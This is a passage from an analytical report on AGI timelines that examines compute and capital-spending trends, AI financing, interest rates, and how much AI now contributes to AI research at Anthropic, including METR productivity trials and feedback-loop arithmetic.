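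| Remote Labor Index | 16.1%, mid-2026 | Passes 50%, if AI is improving across most kinds of work | Stays below about 40% |
| Running a business | Stockholm café lost most of its cash | Some AI-run shops make a profit, though an automated coder doesn't require it | AI-run shops still need people to rescue them |

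## Compute and spending: does progress slow when its inputs stop growing?

AI has improved while companies have kept spending more to train it with more computing power. If progress depends on that growth, it should slow when the growth does, unless AI is by then doing enough of the research to compensate. Figures for compute and spending help us estimate how long the present pace can last, but not how close AGI is.

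### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies' spending on training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and the amount of computing each dollar buys has lately grown about 1.5-fold a year.

Outsiders can no longer track training compute closely. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A slowdown in compute growth could therefore go unnoticed for a year or more.

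Chip sales and data centres are easier to observe. Most figures in the table below come from Epoch AI, including those on Anthropic's spending, which are from its *Our latest work*. The last row, from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), covers Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Input | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
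| Largest training run | About 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) | 5 times a year since 2020 |
| Largest data centre | 1.5 million H100 equivalents, November 2026 | Doubling every 7 months since August 2024 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 20 million H100 equivalents sold in total by the end of 2025 | 2.5 times a year since 2024 |
| OpenAI's data-centre power | 1.9 gigawatts, end of 2025 | Tripled in both 2024 and 2025 |
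| Anthropic's spending on compute | Nearly $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 4 times a year |
| Capital spending by four technology companies | Over $210 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Up 84% in a year |

The largest training runs have been growing about twice as fast as chip sales. That can't go on indefinitely, because a single run can't use more chips than exist.

Growth in chip sales has already slowed once, from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing since 2024, but can't distinguish it from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's rival chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Measuring computing power in H100 equivalents understates how many AI agents the new chips can run, because that depends on memory and the links between chips as well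 as on arithmetic. By Epoch AI's measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Data centre construction gives the earliest warning of a slowdown in compute growth. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will open in 2028 should already be under construction. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Two more doublings would bring it to about 6 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. But Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to be more than twice the size of today's largest site, should have only 3.7 million by then. Unless a bigger site opens first, growth in the largest site's capacity will fall below this trend. Companies could still train larger models by linking several sites.

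### Where the money comes from

In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $640 billion on capital investment that year. By October they expected to spend $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Most of the money goes into data centres and chips. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion before it opens.

Using company filings, Epoch AI found that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their businesses grew 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, and it did so roughly on schedule. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lose $900 billion in value because of AI") reports that in that quarter Amazon, Google and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than they took in, and that only Microsoft had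 cash left over.

The companies are still very profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But to keep spending growing faster than the cash coming in, they now have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings. Google and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* ("They spent a fortune on AI! $497 billion invested in nine months"). Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* ("Big tech: record profits, but Wall Street trembles"). That would leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

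### Why growth should slow around 2030

If OpenAI's electricity use tripled every year, it would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which is close to the average consumption of the whole United States. People who argue from physical limits like this usually expect growth to slow sometime between 2028 and 2032.

The leading AI companies' computing power has so far grown faster than the world's chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

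After that they can't grow much faster than the world's supply. For that supply to quadruple every year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips kept improving at their present rate. If spending started at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch AI suggests, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of today's American GDP. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has started to accelerate the economy dramatically.

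Training time may reach a limit sooner. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI thinks it makes little economic sense to train for more than about nine months, and expects companies to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Chip factories can't expand quickly either. Wiblin says the number of machines able to print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year.

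The cost of running models could also limit progress. Toby Ord has emphasised that when a model gets better answers by computing for longer, someone has to pay for the extra computing every time, whereas a company trains a model only once. This worry has become less pressing since Redwood Research found that AI's cost had stayed near 3% of a human's on METR's tasks. Wiblin points out that this leaves room for a one-off gain, because an AI could spend roughly 30 times as long on an important problem before it cost as much as a person. He adds that thinking longer doesn't always help much.

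### How sharp the slowdown would be

Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029, and simple arithmetic supports that view. Suppose the total computing power of the chips bought each year had been growing 2.5-fold annually, and then spending on chips froze. Companies would still add each year's better chips to the ones they already had. If no old chips wore out, the world's computing power would grow by about 90% in the first year and 60% in the third. Growth would then approach 50% a year, the rate at which chips improve, so the slowdown would be large but gradual.

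Money is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion. Broadcom, which profits from some of the chips Anthropic installs, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected loans but wanted 8.5% on another $4.5 billion without that protection.

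These deals are good evidence that AI companies can raise tens of billions of dollars against revenue they haven't yet earned, but weaker evidence that they could raise the trillions that fourfold growth would require by 2029. Broadcom and Google guaranteed some of the rent on the data centres, so they could lose money if AI revenue falls short. Trouble at one AI company could therefore make it harder for others to borrow.

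### What it would mean to reach 2031 without AGI

If progress depends on inputs that will soon grow more slowly, the chance of reaching AGI is unusually high in the next few years. We would also learn less from a year without AGI in the early 2030s than from one now, because AI would improve less during that year.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that each tenfold increase in effective compute is equally likely to produce AGI, and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year while effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If growth slows to 4.5-fold a year at the start of 2031, there are a little over half as many tenfold increases per year, and her yearly chance falls to about 5.7%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, her median arrival date is late 2042, compared with mid-2037 without the slowdown.

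Her assumption is debatable. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea, which researchers could have with any amount of computing power, would lower its yearly chance less. Someone who thinks AI will soon do the research itself would expect growth in effective compute to slow less. And if companies managed to keep their inputs growing at the old rate, reaching 2031 without AGI would be no reason to expect slower progress afterwards.

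### Why spending is weak evidence until then

Spending is one of the many series that both sides expect to rise for now. Even if AI takes decades to spread, as electricity did, someone still has to build its infrastructure, the equivalent of power stations.

Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). This suggests that demand for AI was stronger than analysts had expected, but useful coding agents could produce that demand even if AGI is not close.

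Spending also depends on what investors believe, and their beliefs are based partly on the same benchmark results that forecasters use. A forecaster who treats benchmarks and investment as separate evidence is therefore partly counting the same evidence twice. If investors are wrong, the bubble will look much like a justified boom until the expected revenue fails to appear.

A fall in spending can be misleading too. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because of any change in AI progress. Spending can also rise without adding computing power if components such as memory become more expensive. Memory has grown from 52% to 63% of the cost of AI chips' components since early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

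More computing power produces better models, but better models also bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. After its revenue surged in early 2026, Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google in April for several more gigawatts of computing capacity. Spending and capability would rise together whichever one drove the other, so their correlation can't show how much future progress depends on more spending.

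### Progress per unit of input

A better test is to compare how fast AI improves with how fast its inputs grow. If AI keeps improving at the same rate after compute growth slows, something else must be driving the improvement, most likely better software.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, software efficiency grows threefold, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises 15 points a year. If every tenfold increase in effective compute is worth the same number of points, the calculation goes as follows:

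1. Effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, or 1.18 tenfold increases.
2. Each tenfold increase is therefore worth 15 ÷ 1.18 = 12.8 points.
3. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold, roughly what frozen spending would eventually give, effective compute grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold, or 0.65 tenfold increases.
4. The yearly gain falls to 0.65 × 12.8, or about 8 points.

Software efficiency would have to grow tenfold a year, instead of threefold, for the annual gain to return to 15 points. People who expect AI to take over AI research should expect something like that, unlike those who expect progress to slow. A gain of 15 points in a year when compute grew only 1.5-fold would be strong evidence for the feedback loop.

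But nobody knows how fast software efficiency is growing now. If the true figure is sixfold, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds fewer points, and slower compute growth would slow progress less.

| Present growth in software efficiency | ECI points per tenfold increase in effective compute | Yearly gain if compute grows only 1.5-fold | Software growth needed to keep 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
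| 3 times a year | 12.8 | About 8 points | 10 times a year |
| 6 times a year | 10.2 | About 10 points | 20 times a year |

Some estimates of software's contribution are higher. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of perhaps 60–80% for the share of AI progress that comes from better algorithms, with the rest coming from compute and data. If compute supplied all the rest, the yearly gain would fall only to between 10.5 and 13 points. A forecaster who assumed threefold software growth might mistake a gain of 12 points for proof of a feedback loop when AI researchers had only carried on as before.

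Erdil raises the opposite possibility. He argues that researchers need large experiments to discover most important software improvements, and that many improvements work only in large models. Software progress would then slow when compute growth does. If software growth fell from threefold to 1.7-fold while compute growth fell to 1.5-fold, the gain would be about 5 points a year. Erdil, who has helped estimate software efficiency, thinks researchers still understand the concept poorly.

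Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout, yet the ECI rose 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning and has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Progress per tenfold increase in training compute therefore rose from about 9 points to 20. Better software may not explain all of this increase, since Epoch AI notes that companies began using more reinforcement learning, and more computing power on each answer, at about the same time. The main weakness of this measure is that the training figures leave out the computing power used on each answer, which is also an input.

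METR avoided part of this problem when it investigated Anthropic, because it could ask about the inputs. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. That makes the doubling better evidence for short timelines than a jump that a larger training run could explain, such as Claude Mythos Preview's. But the speed-up fell from about 2 times to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic had partly been catching up.

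Forecasters can use this measure before 2030. AI companies expand their compute at different rates, so a company whose compute growth had slowed would provide an early test of whether progress slows too. The test would require companies to report, at least to an independent body such as METR, how much compute they use for training, experiments and serving customers. Without those figures, forecasters could mistake a slowdown in software progress for a shortage of chips, or the reverse.

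### Interest rates and share prices

Investors might collectively know more about AI timelines than any single forecaster. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should reveal what investors expect. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now. They would save less and borrow more, which would push real interest rates up.

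A standard equation in economics gives a sense of the size:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth in their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, while expected growth of 10% gives 11%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add roughly two percentage points. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far below such levels, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within the next 30 years.

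Long-term interest rates are a useful indicator in principle because short and long timelines predict very different rates. An ordinary boom in chatbots shouldn't raise them by eight percentage points. But low rates could also mean that few investors have thought about AGI, or that those who have can't move a market as large as government bonds. Investors who feared that AI would take their jobs might even save more, which would lower rates.

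A rise in interest rates has also become harder to interpret since 2023. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. That borrowing could raise rates whether or not the data centres ever produce AGI, and so could government deficits. A half-point rise would therefore prove little, but a rise of several points in long-term real rates, with no comparable jump in borrowing, would be hard to explain without much higher expectations of growth or danger.

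Share prices are more ambiguous. An AI company can be highly valued because it sells good office software, and a belief in AGI could lower some share prices by raising interest rates or threatening existing businesses. After the results for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together lost nearly $900 billion of market value, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 13%. Finance.ua links Alphabet's fall partly to slower growth in its search business, where AI answers weren't yet earning as much from advertising as ordinary links. Investors were judging when the spending would pay off, and a technology can improve quickly while losing money for its owners.

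The rent for AI chips is a more direct measure. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that rents should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip can then do more valuable work. The rise in H100 rents during 2026 fits that account, although a chip shortage during an ordinary boom would also raise them. Rents would be more informative once companies had cleared the backlog of orders. If rents for old chips still rose when new ones were plentiful, the most likely reason would be that better software had made the old chips more useful.

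## AI's share of research work: is a feedback loop forming?

If growth in computing power slows around 2030, AI will need better software to keep improving at its present rate. People with short timelines expect AI to produce most of that software. The table lists four data series on how much of this work AI already does, ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Series | What it measures | Who measures it | Change so far |
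|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Lines in Anthropic's production code that the company can trace to Claude | Anthropic | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Share of research led by AI | Work in which Claude does most of a task while a person supervises | Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Speed-up of workers | Speed or output with AI, compared with no AI | METR in trials, Anthropic in staff polls | Trials: 0.84 times, then 1.04–1.2. Polls: 1.25 times, then 4 |
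| Speed-up of AI progress | Yearly rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores, compared with the rise before October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data | 1.9 times |

The first three could all rise without a feedback loop, because none of them shows whether better AI is arriving any sooner.

### Who writes the code

The 80% figure is, if anything, slightly low, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude writes and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary software that generates code. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

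AI can write a high share of the code without saving any time. If an engineer lets Claude write a whole program, then spends the saved hours checking it, AI's share of that code goes from 0% to 100% but the work takes just as long. This share also has little room left to rise, so it will soon flatten whether timelines are short or long.

The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years without change. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody had planned to do it, so Anthropic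 didn't save four years of work.

Code output is also rising outside AI companies. Programmers and their AI agents made about a billion commits (saved changes to code) on the hosting site GitHub in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week. That is about fourteen times the 2025 rate, but software has not improved by nearly as much.

### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

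Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes it ten times faster. The other work still takes 60% of the original time and coding now takes 4%, so the research takes 64% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

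| Share of research time that AI speeds up | That part becomes 4 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 2.1 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The speed-up changes much more from row to row than from column to column. Once AI codes quickly, even faster coding adds little, and the speed-up depends on whether AI can take over other parts of the job.

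Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers began producing code faster than they could review it, so the company had Claude review every proposed change as well. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on its old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A company can therefore move down the table by removing one bottleneck, but it will then run into the next one.

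Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Kwa (2026) questions that assumption, using the eightfold rise in code. If every research result always needed the same amount of code, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only double the number of results. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that it could also only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means that either much of the new code has little use or researchers now use code in place of other work. They might, for instance, run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

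Kwa assumes that the new lines of code are as good as the old ones and no wordier, and concludes that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. A common formula in economics gives a similar answer. If coding used to take 40% of the time and researchers can substitute fairly easily between code and other work, eight times the code gives 8^0.4, or 2.3 times the research. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Another reader suggested that people may be testing more product ideas and finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa's figure is probably too high, since Anthropic says that some of the new code is lower-priority work.

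### How much research AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as coding. It rates work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic counts the AI as leading the work. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, and more than 90% of the total was at AL3 or above.

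None of the work had reached AL5. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use by itself. Anthropic built the index, which it calls a prototype, from internal records such as Slack messages.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, a group of Claude agents led research on an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method then failed to transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the research,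 though successful, did little to improve Anthropic's products.

We also can't tell from the index how much time AI saves. Suppose its percentages are shares of the time the work would have taken people without AI, that 64% of the work is at AL3, and that the 26% Claude leads now takes people no time. Research would be 1.35 times as fast if collaboration saves no time, and 2.4 times as fast if it halves the time people need for the work at AL3.

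In a post that Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. These dates are plausible on the short-timelines view, but Anthropic's headline series has only two data points, and companies tend to automate the easiest work first.

### Timing people with and without AI

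METR has run the best-designed tests of whether AI makes programmers faster. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes the first, from 2025. Sixteen developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most chose the coding tool Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

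The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20% faster. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the tasks done with AI were simply harder. But the result applies to models that are now old and to developers who knew their code extremely well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. It paid them $50 an hour and again asked them to list each task in advance. The estimated speed-up was only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but some developers who expected a lot from AI had stayed away. METR (2026) warned that the true speed-up could be much higher for the developers and tasks missing from the trial.

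Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI makes her 1.1 times as fast on half of them and three times as fast on the other half. If she enters only the first half in the trial, METR measures a speedup of 1.1 times, though AI makes her about 1.6 times as fast overall. METR thought this selection problem serious enough to start redesigning the study.

Anthropic has asked its staff how much AI models increase their productivity. In September 2025, the median answer was that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made people 1.25 times as fast. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 people from its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. By October, according to The Indian Express, staff in informal Slack polls estimated they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, twice what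 they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. Anthropic had chosen the first group from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding agent, so the polls covered different kinds of people. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic hasn't put the brakes on AI") reports that METR called the October answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

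In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that for a fourfold productivity gain to be real, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one without AI in which every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour. If that were true, he would move his timelines much earlier. His private estimate for AI research staff was about 1.7 times, well above the results of METR's trials and well below those of the polls.

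### From uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project turns estimates like these into a forecast for the automated coder. Its simplest model assumes that the extra speed from AI, meaning coding uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

With Kokotajlo's figures (an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling every five months), the formula again gives 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If uplift in August was only 1.1, the extra speed must grow from 0.1 to 19. That takes 7.6 doublings, or about 38 months, which moves the date to October 2029.

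So confusing engineers who are twice as fast with engineers who are barely faster changes the date by less than a year and a half, even though the error looks large today, and the doubling time can matter more.

| Uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 26 months | 38 months | 76 months |
| 2 times | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
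| 4 times | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

The forecast assumes that the extra speed will keep doubling about every five months. That rate comes mainly from the staff polls. In the seven months between the polls of September 2025 and spring 2026, the extra speed rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

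He knows that Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate, but he argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown a lot. That is true if they exaggerate the *extra* speed by a constant factor, which cancels out, but not if they exaggerate their *total* speed. In METR's first trial, developers thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed when the real figure was 0.84, an exaggeration of about 1.4 times. Correcting the polls by the same factor lowers the reported speed of 4 times normal to 2.8, and the 1.25 to less than 1. AI would then have been slowing people down in September 2025, and there would be no doubling time to calculate.

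The October polls give some support to the faster estimates. If the figure staff reported rose from 4 to 12 in about seven months, the extra speed doubled roughly every four months. But the polls weren't designed for comparison. Taken literally, a figure of 12 would also mean the automated coder is only about four months away, even with Kokotajlo's slower doubling time.

Growth could also slow down. Brendan Halstead suspects that engineers might come to be held back mainly by AI's judgement and trustworthiness, which might improve more slowly than its technical skill. If each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, the 21 months would become 29 and the 38 would become 75. In the group's full model, the doublings get shorter instead, as AI takes over the last few coding tasks. METR's trials can't show which is right, because the first found no speed-up and the second missed many of the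 people and tasks that AI helps most.

### Is AI progress itself faster?

METR's investigation of Anthropic avoids the problem of relying on people's own sense of how fast they work. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staffing and algorithmic efficiency, and Anthropic's internal analyses. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, which is the best evidence so far that a feedback loop is forming. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was.

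The result also carries weight because people who follow the subject closely didn't expect it. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, by the technology writer Lorica (2026), gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR also thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models, three of which the company finished training between July and October. Outsiders can't test these models or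 see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

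### The case against a loop

Until November, sceptics could cite Anthropic's public risk report from August, which said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

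The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no bearing on timelines, so the August statement is poor evidence against a feedback loop. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The order of events is a better reason for doubt. Anthropic's progress sped up from October 2025, but Claude was still leading less than 1% of its research in February 2026, so AI-led research can't have caused the first months of the acceleration. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and thinks AI's contribution has grown since. Anthropic also told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, so a low share of AI-led work doesn't rule out a sizeable effect.

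AI progress also sped up when reasoning models appeared, apparently without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found strong evidence of this acceleration in three of four measures. The best fit for those three was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. A new training method could produce the same pattern at Anthropic. A pace that kept rising would be harder to produce this way, because each further rise would need another new method.

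Wiblin doubts that the loop would be strong even if it formed. An AI researcher told him that some of the researcher's own doctoral work, which took a year a decade ago, would now take an afternoon thanks to shared code and other tools. Researchers have become hundreds of times more productive on those tasks, but the field has advanced at a roughly constant pace because the problems have become harder. Anthropic's research team has also grown from tens of people to thousands without a radical change in its speed. Wiblin reads Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview as implying that the company considers chips a much more important input than staff.

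Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. Suppose the pace of progress rises as some fixed power of how much each researcher produces:

1. If researchers produce 4 times as much with AI, and this has raised the pace to 1.8 times, the power is ln 1.8 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.42.
2. To double the pace again, each researcher would have to produce 2^(1/0.42), or about 5 times as much as now.
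3. If researchers already produce 12 times as much, the power is only about 0.24, and doubling the pace again would take a further 19-fold rise.

The staff polls therefore fit poorly with a strong loop. The more AI has raised researchers' productivity, the less each gain in productivity has contributed to progress. If the true gain is closer to Greenblatt's 1.7 times, the power is about 1.1, and a further doubling would need researchers to produce only 1.9 times as much. This calculation ignores delays between doing research and releasing a better model, so it could understate the loop's strength.

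METR looked for signs that chips, data or a shortage of new algorithms would stop further progress in the next 12 months, and found no significant ones. This partly answers Wiblin, but METR isn't confident in the finding because its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Naam objects that AI does much worse on OpenAI's real research tasks than on benchmarks, and that the length of the research tasks it can finish has grown slowly. Anthropic's figures from its own work are more encouraging, with Claude succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. However, a copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction.

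Both companies' figures also depend on what people ask AI to do. If researchers give their agents messier work as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Even if Naam is right about how little AI can finish alone, an assistant that often needs help can still save its users a lot of time. So his evidence counts more strongly against fully automated research in 2027 than against METR's finding that AI has already sped up research.

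### Watching the share and the pace together

AI's share of research and the pace of AI progress are much more informative together than separately. If a feedback loop is forming, progress should speed up as AI does more of the research. If chips or human judgement limit research, as in the long-timelines view, AI's share can keep rising without progress speeding up.

| AI's share of research | Pace of AI progress | Likeliest explanation |
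|---|---|---|
| Rises | Accelerates | A feedback loop, provided that growth in compute hasn't also sped up |
| Rises | Stays flat | AI does work that wasn't holding research back, or problems get harder as fast as AI helps |
| Stays flat | Accelerates | More computing power or a new training method |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | AI has stopped improving at research, and nothing else has sped it up |

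The evidence from 2026 fits the first row, but if the rate of progress doubled only once, later evidence will fit the second. The next year should be more decisive. Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. If Claude leads more than half of the company's research by August 2027, someone with short timelines should expect the scores to be rising by perhaps 45 points a year, three times the rate before October 2025. Someone who expects chips to limit progress should expect at most 29. These thresholds are inferences, since neither side has stated any. After a year of faster progress, METR's margin of error ran from about 23 to 43 points, so another year of data might be just enough to separate the two views.

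Narayanan and Kapoor could accept either result. Someone who expects AI progress on messy work to lag would want to see the same acceleration on tests such as the Remote Labor Index.

To run the test properly, outsiders would need the same figures from several companies, since a single company can speed up just by catching up with its rivals. At present they depend on whatever companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this disclosure as "patchy". Anthropic has said it will keep publishing its automation figures.

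*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies also track how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes on capital, such as chips, instead of people. Tracking time would fill the biggest gap in the present data. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup from AI depends on how much of researchers' time goes on work that AI can speed up, and no AI company publishes that share. If people at Anthropic now spend most of their week choosing experiments and waiting for chips, even a Claude that wrote all the code instantly would barely change the pace of research.

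## Revenue, jobs and growth: how late do the economic data arrive?

Outsiders can check most economic data more easily than AI companies' figures on their own research, but AI can affect the economy only after it is used outside the laboratory. The table lists five kinds of economic data, starting with the one that AI should affect soonest. All except revenue are for the United States.

| Series | Recent value | Publication delay | Revisions | What else moves it |
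|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | Over $40 billion a year at OpenAI, August 2026 | Days to months, through announcements and leaks | No official ones | Prices, and the share of chips that serve customers |
| Adoption | AI helped with 3.35% of work hours, 2024 | Weeks for surveys of firms, longer for hours | New question wording can change the result | Employers' rules, and AI features bundled into office software |
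| Employment in exposed jobs | 13% relative fall for workers aged 22–25 (2025 study) | About a week for total employment, months for studies | About 0.9 million jobs in one annual correction | Interest rates and earlier over-hiring |
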